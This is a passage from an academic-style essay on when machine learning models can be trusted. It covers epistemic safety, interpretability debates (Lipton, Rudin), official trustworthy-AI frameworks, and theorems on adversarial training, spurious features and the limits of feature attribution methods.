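Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, accepts that reliable models can give justified beliefs but argues that trust requires more. On this account, trusting a model means treating its output as sufficient for belief, with no further inquiry.

1. A model is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to believe its outputs appropriately.
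2. It is appropriate to believe something only if one knows it.
3. One knows something only if one could not easily have been wrong about it.
4. A reliable model can give a correct output that could easily have been wrong.
5. So reliability is not enough for trustworthiness.

The fourth step rests on two well-known examples. In the first, someone looks at a stopped clock that shows 8:14 when the time happens to be 8:14. Her belief is true, and she has good reason for it because clocks are usually right, but she doesn't know the time. In the second, a court considers a bus crash in a city where one company runs 80% of the buses. Blaming that company would be right more often than not, but the court wouldn't know that the company was responsible, because the percentage has no direct connection to this crash.

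Vandenburgh thinks the bus case is closer to machine learning. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that never predicts it is right 98% of the time but has learned nothing about anyone's health. Training rewards accuracy, so it can produce subtler versions of this model.

Philosophers call the condition in the third step safety. Write $w$ for the actual situation, $M(w)$ for the model's output in it, and $d$ for the distance between two situations, in the sense of how much would have to be different. The output is safe if

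$$\text{for every } w' \text{ with } d(w,w') < r \text{ and } M(w') = M(w), \quad M(w') \text{ is true in } w',$$

where $r$ marks how far away a situation can be and still count as nearby. In words, wherever the model would have said the same thing in similar circumstances, it would have been right.

The definition of safety resembles that of adversarial robustness, but it uses the distance between situations rather than between images. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, most pixels in the X-ray would change but the situation would hardly differ. If a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the two images would be identical but the situations would be far apart. An adversarial attack also usually changes the output while the right answer stays the same, whereas safety concerns cases where the right answer changes and the output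 stays the same.

Vandenburgh uses this condition to explain why several properties of models matter.

**Causal grounding.** Suppose a model correctly identifies a gull over water, but still answers "gull" when a warbler replaces the gull over the same water. Its original answer was unsafe, because it could easily have been wrong. The model may be very reliable in practice, since gulls tend to appear over water, so reliability alone would not reveal the problem.

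An explanation that highlights the background is useful because it suggests which situations to try when searching for a nearby error, but a suspicious explanation does not prove that there is one. Vandenburgh shows this with a model that has to report whether $x$ is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant input $y$, which is also 0 or 1. The model computes $z = x + 0.3xy$ and answers 1 if $z$ exceeds 0.5. When both inputs are 1, $z$ is 1.3, and an explanation would reasonably list $y$ as a contributor. But $z$ would still be 1 without $y$, and it is always 0 when $x$ is 0, so the model never makes a mistake even though it uses an irrelevant feature.

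**Robustness to distribution shift.** A COVID-19 detector that mistakes SARS for COVID-19 can give safe diagnoses where SARS is rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have been one with SARS. The model is the same in both places, so whether it provides knowledge depends on where people use it. It only has to withstand the distribution shifts they can expect there.

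The case for requiring adversarial robustness is weaker. A determined adversary can also fool people, perhaps by painting mules to look like zebras, yet people still know a zebra when they see one at an ordinary zoo. For Vandenburgh, the need for robustness depends on whether an attack is likely. A hospital might protect its model by controlling who can alter the images, without making the model robust. On social media, where anyone can upload a manipulated picture, the model may need to be robust.

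A reliabilist can reply that this is still a demand for reliability, measured over a wider set of situations. The reply has some force because the account leaves "nearby" undefined, and Vandenburgh's examples seem to use two different standards. The warbler over water is nearby because only one thing has changed, while the SARS patient is nearby because such a patient is fairly probable given the model's output. These standards can conflict. If warblers almost never fly over water, the warbler case is a small change but a very improbable one, so the gull answer was safe by the standard of probability. By that standard, the spurious feature would matter only where exceptions are common, which is also when it lowers reliability. Vandenburgh acknowledges that it is hard to decide how far to treat animals and backgrounds as independent.

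The second premise is also open to doubt. A doctor who orders a biopsy because a model's output raises her estimate of the probability of cancer acts sensibly without knowing that the patient has cancer. Vandenburgh's conclusion does not cover her, since she does not treat the output as enough reason to believe that the patient has cancer. The conclusion applies most strongly to models that make decisions on their own.

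### What interpretability is supposed to achieve

Krishnan's complaint about the word "interpretability" has an earlier source. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers rarely defined it and wanted it for at least five purposes:

- trust in the model
- hypotheses about causes
- good performance in unfamiliar conditions
- useful information for a human decision-maker
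- fair and ethical decisions

According to Lipton, these all involve a gap between the score that training optimises and what people want from the model.

Trust is one of the vaguest of the five. If it means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease, an explanation could put people at ease without serving any other purpose. Trust might also mean confidence that the model will meet the real objective when this differs from the training objective. A police force could trust a model to forecast recorded crime and still doubt that it accounts for racial bias in the records. Or trust might mean willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong. Handing over control does little harm if the model fails only on cases that people also get wrong, but if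 it fails on cases that people find easy, someone should keep watching it.

Besides the aims, Lipton divides the methods into post hoc explanations, which leave the model as it is, and transparency, which concerns the model itself. A model is transparent in one of three senses if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, understand each part separately, or understand the training procedure well enough to prove that it settles on one solution. A linear model, a weighted sum of its inputs, meets the third condition but can fail the first two. Nobody can work through one with thousands of inputs, and its individual weights can mislead. For example, the apparent effect of vaccination on flu risk can switch from positive to negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

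Transparency does not make a model robust. The credit-scoring company FICO chose its type of model partly because it is interpretable, but Lipton notes that applicants can raise their scores by requesting higher credit limits, without becoming any more able to repay.

Lipton asks authors to state what they want interpretability to achieve and to show that their method achieves it. He rightly does not treat vagueness in the literature as an objection to every use of the idea. Authors who want interpretability to expose spurious features can state that aim clearly, and Jacovi and colleagues' definition of warranted trust removes much of the ambiguity about trust. Experiments are needed to show whether a method achieves its aim.

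### The case for models that people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that decisions about bail or medical treatment should use models that people can read directly. Neither reliabilists nor most makers of explanation methods share this position.

1. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it could replace the black box.
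2. So a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere.
3. A user who cannot tell where it is wrong cannot fully trust the explanation, or the model on the strength of it.
4. For many high-stakes problems there is a readable model that is just as accurate.
5. Those decisions should therefore use the readable model.

Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. It can also match the model's outputs but misdescribe how the model produces them. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's correlations with age and criminal history. If so, the approximation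 matched the scores by using a feature that COMPAS does not use.

The second step of her argument holds only for explanations that try to reproduce a model's outputs. An explanation can also be a true statement about one part of the model's behaviour. "This network stops answering 'horse' when the source tag is removed" is accurate, though it could not replace the network. Rudin is right that such statements leave much out. Her example is a pair of heat maps, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that looked almost the same. They showed which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

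Her evidence for the fourth step is stronger. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS, working from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, produced a model that fits in a sentence: predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. CORELS searches for the rule list $f$ that minimises

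$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies example } i] \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and size is the number of rules. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Problems of this type are very hard in general, but the program found the best possible list for the Florida data in under a minute.

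The comparison is weaker evidence about complex models than it seems, because COMPAS, as Rudin says, is not a machine learning model, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. She also reports that standard machine learning methods predict rearrest about as well as readable ones, which is more relevant. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the models and correcting the data.

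She described that project again in an August 2026 interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026). Her first attempt used a black box, and its repair suggestions made no sense. When she showed simple models to the power engineers, they found faults in both the models and the data, and accuracy rose above that of any of the black boxes.

Rudin also described mathematical results that explain why simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. When outcomes are noisy, the data do not clearly favor either kind, and many different models fit equally well. Statisticians call this collection of models the Rashomon set, and a large set is likely to include some simple ones. If two models have the same test score but only one uses a spurious feature such as the source tag, a person who can read both models has a reason to prefer the one without it that the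 score does not provide.

Babic and colleagues share Rudin's low opinion of post hoc explanations, many of which approximate a complicated model with a simple one near a single case and may not match it elsewhere. But they also raise the main objection, which is that readable models are difficult to build for text and images, and that a simple model as good as a large foundation model may not exist. They conclude that people can trust a model nobody can explain if it is reliable and if there are good moral reasons for the benefits and harms of its use.

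Rudin maintains that developers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy, but her argument from noise does little to support this. That argument suits questions in which chance plays a large part, such as whether a person will be arrested again, while there is rarely much doubt about whether a photograph shows a horse. Her case is therefore strongest for tables of meaningful data, such as criminal records, and weaker for most of the image models in which researchers have found spurious features.

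Rudin also overstates what inspection achieves. She writes that an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have ensured that people noticed the signs of portable equipment in Zech and colleagues' X-rays. But people can miss what an explanation shows them, as they did with the padding in the aeroplane heat maps.

Rudin's two policy proposals avoid some of this difficulty by making developers address the dispute over accuracy separately for each use. One would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. The other would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

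### Official definitions of trustworthy AI

Governments have had to define trustworthiness while this debate continues. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which list seven requirements, including transparency and technical robustness. The EU's AI Act, which the Commission says is meant to foster trustworthy AI, turns similar ideas into legal duties. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023.

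| | Transparency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Records of data and decisions, explanations suited to the audience, and notice that people are dealing with AI | Resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy and reproducible results |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Enough transparency for the organisations using a system to interpret its output and use it properly | Appropriate accuracy, resilience to errors, and protection against attacks, including adversarial examples |
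| NIST framework | Information about the system, with accounts of how it works and what its outputs mean | Steady performance in varied circumstances, and resistance to attack |

The AI Act's duties in the table do not yet apply. An amending law took effect in July 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it postponed the rules for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the 2027 date will generally be exempt unless substantially modified.

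The transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since August 2026, according to the European Commission's timeline. They concern disclosure, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine or that a picture is artificial, not how a model reaches its decisions.

None of the three documents treats transparency or robustness as sufficient. The EU guidelines say that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, and that none of these is enough by itself. For black boxes that nobody can explain, they suggest other measures, such as keeping records that an auditor can check. The AI Act has separate requirements for matters such as data quality and human oversight, and does not require a model to be simple enough to read.

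NIST's position is closest to the reliabilists' because it treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthiness. However, it also describes accurate but opaque systems as undesirable and warns that improving one characteristic can weaken another.

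## Mathematical results on robust training and on explanations

Mathematical results also support NIST's warning that improving one characteristic of a system can weaken another. In problems simple enough to solve exactly, researchers have proved how adversarial training changes the features a model uses and how little some popular explanations reveal about those features.

### A tradeoff between accuracy and robustness

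Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, analyse an artificial problem with one strong feature and many weak ones. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

The strong feature $x_1$ usually equals the label. Each of the $d$ weak features is mostly noise, but its average is shifted slightly towards the label.

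With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise. The average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise pushes it more than three standard deviations against the true sign. A classifier that uses the average is therefore right about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only the strong feature.

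An attacker who can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 0.06$ can move each weak feature 0.06 against the label. This centres the average on $-0.03y$, and the first classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, and the second classifier's accuracy stays at 95%.

Combining the features differently does not avoid the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with ordinary accuracy $1-\delta$ has an accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$ against an attacker with a budget of at least $2\eta$. For $p = 0.95$ the limit is $19\delta$, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can be at most 76% accurate. At 95% ordinary accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature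 reaches it.

The proof is short. Let $e_r$ be the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs whose strong feature is right, and $e_w$ its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong, so that $\delta = p\,e_r + (1-p)\,e_w$. The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would if the label were the opposite one. An attacked input whose strong feature is right therefore looks like an ordinary input with the opposite label whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier gets the attacked input right only when it would get the ordinary one wrong, which happens with probability $e_w$. The same reasoning gives $e_r$ for attacked inputs whose strong feature is wrong. The accuracy under attack is then

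$$p\,e_w + (1-p)\,e_r \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\Big[(1-p)\,e_w + p\,e_r\Big] = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

where the inequality holds because $p$ is at least one half. The amount of training data does not appear anywhere, so collecting more data would not help.

### Why robust training drops brittle features

For a classifier that takes the sign of a weighted sum, the worst attack reduces the margin, the amount by which the sum favours the right label, by $\varepsilon$ times the total of the absolute weights. In the example above, a unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.03 to the margin on average, but the attack subtracts 0.06, so the weight does not help in adversarial training. A unit of weight on the strong feature adds 0.9 on average, and the attack again subtracts only 0.06.

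Tsipras and colleagues prove this for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, when the weak features are slightly stronger ($\eta$ of at least 0.04 when $d$ is 10,000). Ordinary training gives the classifier more than 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives every weak feature a weight of exactly zero, and the classifier's accuracy is 95% with or without an attack.

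They found the same pattern when they trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s, using each pixel as a feature. On the training images, adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy from 98% to 94% and raised accuracy under attack from 14% to 76%. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the robust one gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the attack budget. Ordinary training on only a few of the best-correlated pixels produced an even more robust classifier.

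One objection is that people seem to recognise real photographs both accurately and robustly, while the theorem assumes a problem that no classifier can solve that way. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current models may get part of their accuracy from such features and would lose that part under robust training.

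For the argument from robustness to trust, the more important limitation is that the theorem does not depend on which features are core. Suppose the strong feature is the animal's shape, which the model reads correctly 95% of the time, and the weak ones are traces of sensor noise. Adversarial training then removes the noise and keeps the shape, as its advocates hope. But suppose the strong feature is snow, which matches the label in 95% of photographs, and the weak ones are 10,000 faint details of fur that differ between wolves and dogs. The mathematics is identical, so adversarial training removes the fur details and keeps the snow. The theorem supports the claim that robust training removes non-robust features, but it gives no reason to expect the remaining features to be core.

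### Why a robust model may start to use a spurious feature

Moayeri and colleagues go further and prove that adversarial training can make a model use a spurious feature that ordinary training would ignore. In their regression problem, the quantity to predict is $Y = \langle X, \theta^{*}\rangle + W$, a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. The inputs have a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The spurious inputs correlate with the core ones, but their true weights in $\theta^{*}$ are zero. A model with weights $\theta$ has a mean squared error of

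$$\sigma_\theta^2 = (\theta-\theta^{*})^{\top}\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^{*}) + \sigma_W^2,$$

where $\sigma_W^2$ is the variance of the noise. Ordinary training on enough data finds $\theta^{*}$, and so gives the spurious features no weight.

An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can increase the size of the model's error on any input by $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_q$ depends on the type of attack. It is the ordinary length of the weight vector for an $\ell_2$ attack and the sum of the absolute weights for an $\ell_\infty$ attack. For an $\ell_1$ attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, it is the largest single weight. Adding this amount to each error, squaring and averaging gives the theorem:

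$$L(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2, \qquad c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80, \quad c_2 = 1 - c_1^2 \approx 0.36.$$

The constant $c_1$ appears because a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$ has an average size of $c_1\sigma$.

The loss rises with both the model's error and the size of its weights. The true weights $\theta^{*}$ minimize the error, but other weights may be smaller, and smaller weights lower the loss more when the budget is larger.

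Moayeri and colleagues explain the result as a game. If the model uses only core features, an $\ell_2$ attacker spends the whole budget on them, and the model would then gain by using the untouched spurious features. The reverse happens if the model uses only spurious features. The model does best by using both, which forces the attacker to split the budget. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every feature by the full amount at once, so the model gains nothing by spreading its weights.

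The loss rises with both error and norm, so the best weights have the smallest error possible for their norm. For some penalty $\lambda$, the best weights under an $\ell_2$ attack therefore minimise $\sigma_\theta^2 + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$, as in ridge regression, and those under an $\ell_\infty$ attack minimise $\sigma_\theta^2 + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_1$, as in the lasso. Ridge regression tends to share weight among correlated features, while the lasso tends to give weight to one and exactly zero to the others.

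This illustrative example does not come from Moayeri and colleagues. A core feature with variance 1 completely determines the answer, so the true weights are 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one. The two features have a correlation of 0.8. The last two rows double the spurious feature's scale, as a change of units would. A model that always predicted the average would have an error of 1.

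| Penalty | Core weight | Spurious weight | Error in training | Error if the correlation disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Lasso, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Lasso, $\lambda = 0.5$, spurious feature doubled | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Lasso, $\lambda = 1.5$, spurious feature doubled | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 1.18 |

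The ridge model gives the spurious feature almost half as much weight as the core one, and its error triples when the correlation disappears. The lasso model gives the spurious feature no weight unless that feature's scale exceeds 1.25. Lasso shrinks the core weight, which leaves an error proportional to the core feature. The spurious feature gets a weight only if it reduces that error more, per unit of weight, than the core feature does, which requires 0.8 times its scale to exceed 1. Above a scale of 1.25, a large enough penalty removes the core feature, and the resulting model does worse than a constant guess once the correlation disappears.

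These penalties correspond to large attacks. In Moayeri and colleagues' loss, a ridge penalty of 0.5 matches an attack budget of about 0.91, nearly one standard deviation of the core feature. Below a budget of about 0.48, the best weights stay at 1 for the core feature and 0 for the spurious one, because the answer in this example contains no noise and any departure from a perfect fit raises the loss relatively sharply. If there were any noise, training with even the smallest $\ell_2$ budget would put some weight on the spurious feature.

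*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that a similar threshold exists for finite datasets with more features than examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly. Up to a certain budget, adversarial training produces the smallest of these, and beyond it the perfect fit is no longer the best solution. Ridge regression and the lasso, by contrast, no longer fit the data perfectly with any penalty. The methods can be very close when there are fewer features than examples. On records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training and the lasso produced almost indistinguishable weights.

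Moayeri and colleagues also solved their problem numerically, with two core and three spurious features. For $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, a larger budget moved more of the weight to the spurious features. With $\ell_1$ attacks and a large budget, the spurious features' share of the squared weights levelled off at the proportion of features that were spurious. The damage an $\ell_1$ attack can do depends only on the largest weight, so the model does best by making all the weights equal, regardless of which features are spurious. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the model used the spurious features only after the researchers scaled those features up. When the researchers disturbed the spurious correlations, models trained on all the features consistently lost more accuracy than models restricted to the core ones.

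The importance of scale fits the example of wolves in snow, because many details of the animal are much fainter than the contrast between snow and grass. But the theorem is limited to a problem that favours its conclusion. Ordinary training ignores the spurious features completely in this problem, so adversarial training can only leave the model's reliance on them at zero or increase it. Ordinary image models often use spurious features already, so a useful theory also has to allow for adversarial training to reduce that reliance.

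### When robust training reduces reliance on a spurious feature

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study a problem in which improvement is possible. The model sees a noisy version of the core feature, so the spurious feature carries extra information about the label even during ordinary training. In the simplest case, with one number for each feature,

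$$z_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_1, 1), \qquad z_2 \sim \begin{cases}\mathcal{N}(+y\mu_2, 1) & \text{with probability } \zeta\\ \mathcal{N}(-y\mu_2, 1) & \text{with probability } 1-\zeta.\end{cases}$$

Here $z_1$ is the core feature, $z_2$ is the spurious one, and $\zeta$ is the strength of the spurious correlation. A feature's separability measures how far apart it places the two classes relative to its noise. In general, separability is $m = \mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the feature's mean and $\Sigma$ is its covariance. In this simple case, it is $\mu^2$.

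The best linear classifier for ordinary training data has weights proportional to $\mu_1$ and $\tau\mu_2$, where $\tau$ solves

$$\tau = \tanh\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\zeta}{1-\zeta} - \frac{m_1\,\tau\, m_2}{m_1 + \tau^2 m_2}\right).$$

The first term in the brackets grows with the correlation and increases the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature. The second term, which depends on both separabilities, reduces that reliance.

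Solving the equation for a correlation of 95% shows how much separability matters. If both separabilities are 1, the classifier is right 92% of the time when the spurious feature agrees with the label and 58% of the time when it disagrees. A classifier using only the core feature would be right 84% of the time in both cases. If the spurious separability rises to 4, the first classifier's accuracy becomes 98% when the spurious feature agrees with the label and 28% when it disagrees.

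Adversarial training is hard to analyse directly because the attack changes whenever the model does. Wang and colleagues replace it with a simpler procedure that fits two classifiers, one after the other:

1. Fit the best linear classifier to the ordinary training data.
2. Shift every training example against that classifier, within the attack budget.
3. Fit a second classifier to the shifted data, which stay fixed.
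4. Test both classifiers on ordinary examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label exactly half the time.

If the second classifier scores higher on this balanced test, the attack has reduced the harm done by the spurious feature.

The type of attack determines how much the second classifier subtracts from each weight. When both features count in favour of the label, training against an $\ell_\infty$ attack gives new weights proportional to $\mu_1 - \varepsilon$ and $c\mu_2 - \varepsilon$, where $c$ plays the role of $\tau$ and solves a similar but longer equation. Subtracting the same amount from both removes a larger fraction of the smaller one, so if the core weight was already larger, the classifier relies relatively more on the core feature. With an $\ell_2$ attack, the classifier subtracts from each weight in proportion to its size, and this advantage disappears. The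 final balance between the features also depends on how $c$ changes, so Wang and colleagues solve the equation numerically.

The means ranged from 0.5 to 3, and the budget was 0.01. When the correlation was moderate, the $\ell_\infty$ attack reduced the harm from the spurious feature across a wide range of separabilities. When the correlation was severe, it did so only if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. If the spurious feature was easier to separate, both types of attack made the second classifier worse on the balanced test. The $\ell_2$ attack brought no consistent benefit in any setting.

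Experiments on artificial data with these properties matched the calculations, and so did experiments with standard adversarial training, in which the attack changes at every step. Wang and colleagues did not test real images because separability is hard to measure in them. There is still no full theory of standard adversarial training.

Whether robust training leads a model to core features therefore depends on the data. It makes matters worse under the same conditions that make an ordinary model rely most heavily on the spurious feature, as in the example with accuracies of 98% and 28%.

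### Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

If robust training cannot guarantee that a model uses core features, someone has to check which features it uses. Feature attribution is a common way to do this, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two of its most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can fail. SHAP averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to the feature along a path from a reference input.

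Both methods compare the input $x$ with a baseline $\mu$, such as the training data or an all-black image. Both also have two properties that their users usually regard as strengths. A method is complete if its scores $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X).$$

A feature attribution method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's own function.

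The theorem concerns questions about how the model behaves near the input, such as whether its output would change if one feature moved by up to $\delta$. It requires two assumptions.

- The feature can take values beyond this range, and some of the baseline lies there.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to behave in any chosen way inside the range and to continue as a simple piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

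Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution score, some model in the class has both. Knowing the score therefore doesn't narrow down how the model behaves near the input.

A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the output depends only on the brightness of a patch, the baseline is black (0), and the patch has a brightness of 0.8. Completeness forces the score to equal $f(0.8) - f(0)$. If the output rises from 0 to 1 between brightnesses of 0.2 and 0.5 and then stays flat, the score is 1, although small changes around 0.8 have no effect. If the output instead starts at 0, dips below zero, and then climbs steeply, passing through zero at exactly 0.8, the score is 0, although the output is very sensitive to small changes there. Linearity extends this construction to models with many features.

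To state the consequence precisely, suppose a user sees the attribution scores and has to decide whether the model reacts to a possible spurious feature. Sensitivity is her chance of being right when the model does react, and specificity is her chance of being right when it does not, each taken for the least favourable model in the class. Whatever rule she follows,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

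A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both and so does equally well.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values (the scores SHAP computes) to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on overall survival.

The result concerns the worst case, so the models that developers train in practice may be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even for a very simple family, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with a normally distributed $a$, the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the scores with how the networks responded to small changes. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Three simpler methods, which use only the model's behaviour near the input, did much better on some tabular datasets, but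 no method clearly beat guessing on images.

The image experiments examined single pixels, whereas people who read heat maps usually look at whole regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, but its first assumption means that it does not apply when the baseline lies within the range of changes a user is asking about. This can happen when a user suspects that a model relies on a source tag and wants to know what happens when the tag disappears, which is a large change.

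Bilodeau and colleagues identify several cases where users can get reliable answers. If the model is linear, all the methods they tested recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient, the model's rate of change at the input, correctly shows whether the output reacts to a sufficiently small change. Rudin's readable models also avoid the difficulty, because a reader of Caruana and colleagues' risk curves sees the whole curve instead of one number derived from it.

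The most general escape is to run the model many times with the feature changed. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the feature. For a model whose output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$, Bilodeau and colleagues give a test that uses $n$ random trials and has

$$\text{specificity} = 1, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

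With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials on a single feature detect the reaction at least 92% of the time. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For a watermark covering ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 trials would give a sensitivity above 90%.

The researchers who found the source tags on horse photographs followed a version of this procedure that took less work, using a heat map to decide which feature to change. Attribution can still be used to form a hypothesis under the theorem, but the hypothesis then needs to be tested, especially if it is that a model ignores a feature with a low score.

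*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be at once faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. A computer has checked the proof. The result matters for spurious features because they correlate with core ones by definition, so one good model may rely on the spurious feature and another on the core one. The paper proposes combining scores from many models and leaving some pairs unranked.

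*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can misrepresent even very simple functions that contain one group of correlated features, but that scores for groups of features can avoid the problem. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves impossibility results for gradients as well, many of which apply to any explanation computed from the gradient. So the gradient is not a good general explanation just because it detects very small changes successfully.

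### From linear models to deep networks

A linear model can disprove a general claim about machine learning by serving as a counterexample. Ribeiro and colleagues note that linear models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which disproved some researchers' earlier view that the nonlinearity of deep networks was the cause. Similarly, Moayeri and colleagues' theorem shows that adversarial training does not always move a model towards core features. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem shows that robust training does not always improve ordinary accuracy, as one might expect if it worked like extra practice on difficult examples.

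Such results cannot establish how often deep networks behave the same way, but the loss of accuracy does occur in practice. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR10, the ordinary accuracy of Tsipras and colleagues' network fell from 92.2% to 79.6% after adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. But when they trained on only a few images, especially of handwritten digits, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy. Their theorem applies to unlimited data, so it does not cover that case.

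Moayeri and colleagues list similar gaps in their own theorem. The theorem concerns the average loss over the whole distribution, not over a finite training set, and it assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input. This assumption is reasonable for an animal and its background, but less so for an object's colour, which can be spurious even though it covers the same pixels as the object's shape. The theorem also does not explain why $\ell_\infty$ training reduced some networks' reliance on backgrounds in their experiments. Wang and colleagues' analysis may explain this, but nobody can confirm it without measuring separability in real images.

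Even then, separability might not be the right quantity to measure. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, the average of the 10,000 weak features has a very high separability of 9 because its noise is small. But its signal is also small, so a tiny change to each feature reverses the average. Wang and colleagues' calculations use features with a fixed amount of noise, so separability and robustness rise and fall together, but in a deep network they might not.

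A deeper difference is that linear models use the features they are given, while networks construct their own. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* attempts to include this process. In its model, the real signal depends on whether two inputs agree. No weighted sum of the inputs can express this, so the network has to build the feature during training. The paper calls linear theory useful, but cites evidence that methods for making models robust depend on how features are learned.

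Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about attribution methods applies to flexible models but not to linear ones, so a method that works perfectly on a linear model may still fail on a network. The theorem does not show that a method fails on any particular trained network. To test that, experimenters need networks for which they already know whether the model uses a spurious feature.

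## Experiments on what robust networks learn

Researchers can control which features a network uses by building training images in which only some features predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues did this to test whether adversarial examples come from features that help a network classify ordinary photographs. They used CIFAR10 and nine animal classes from ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection.

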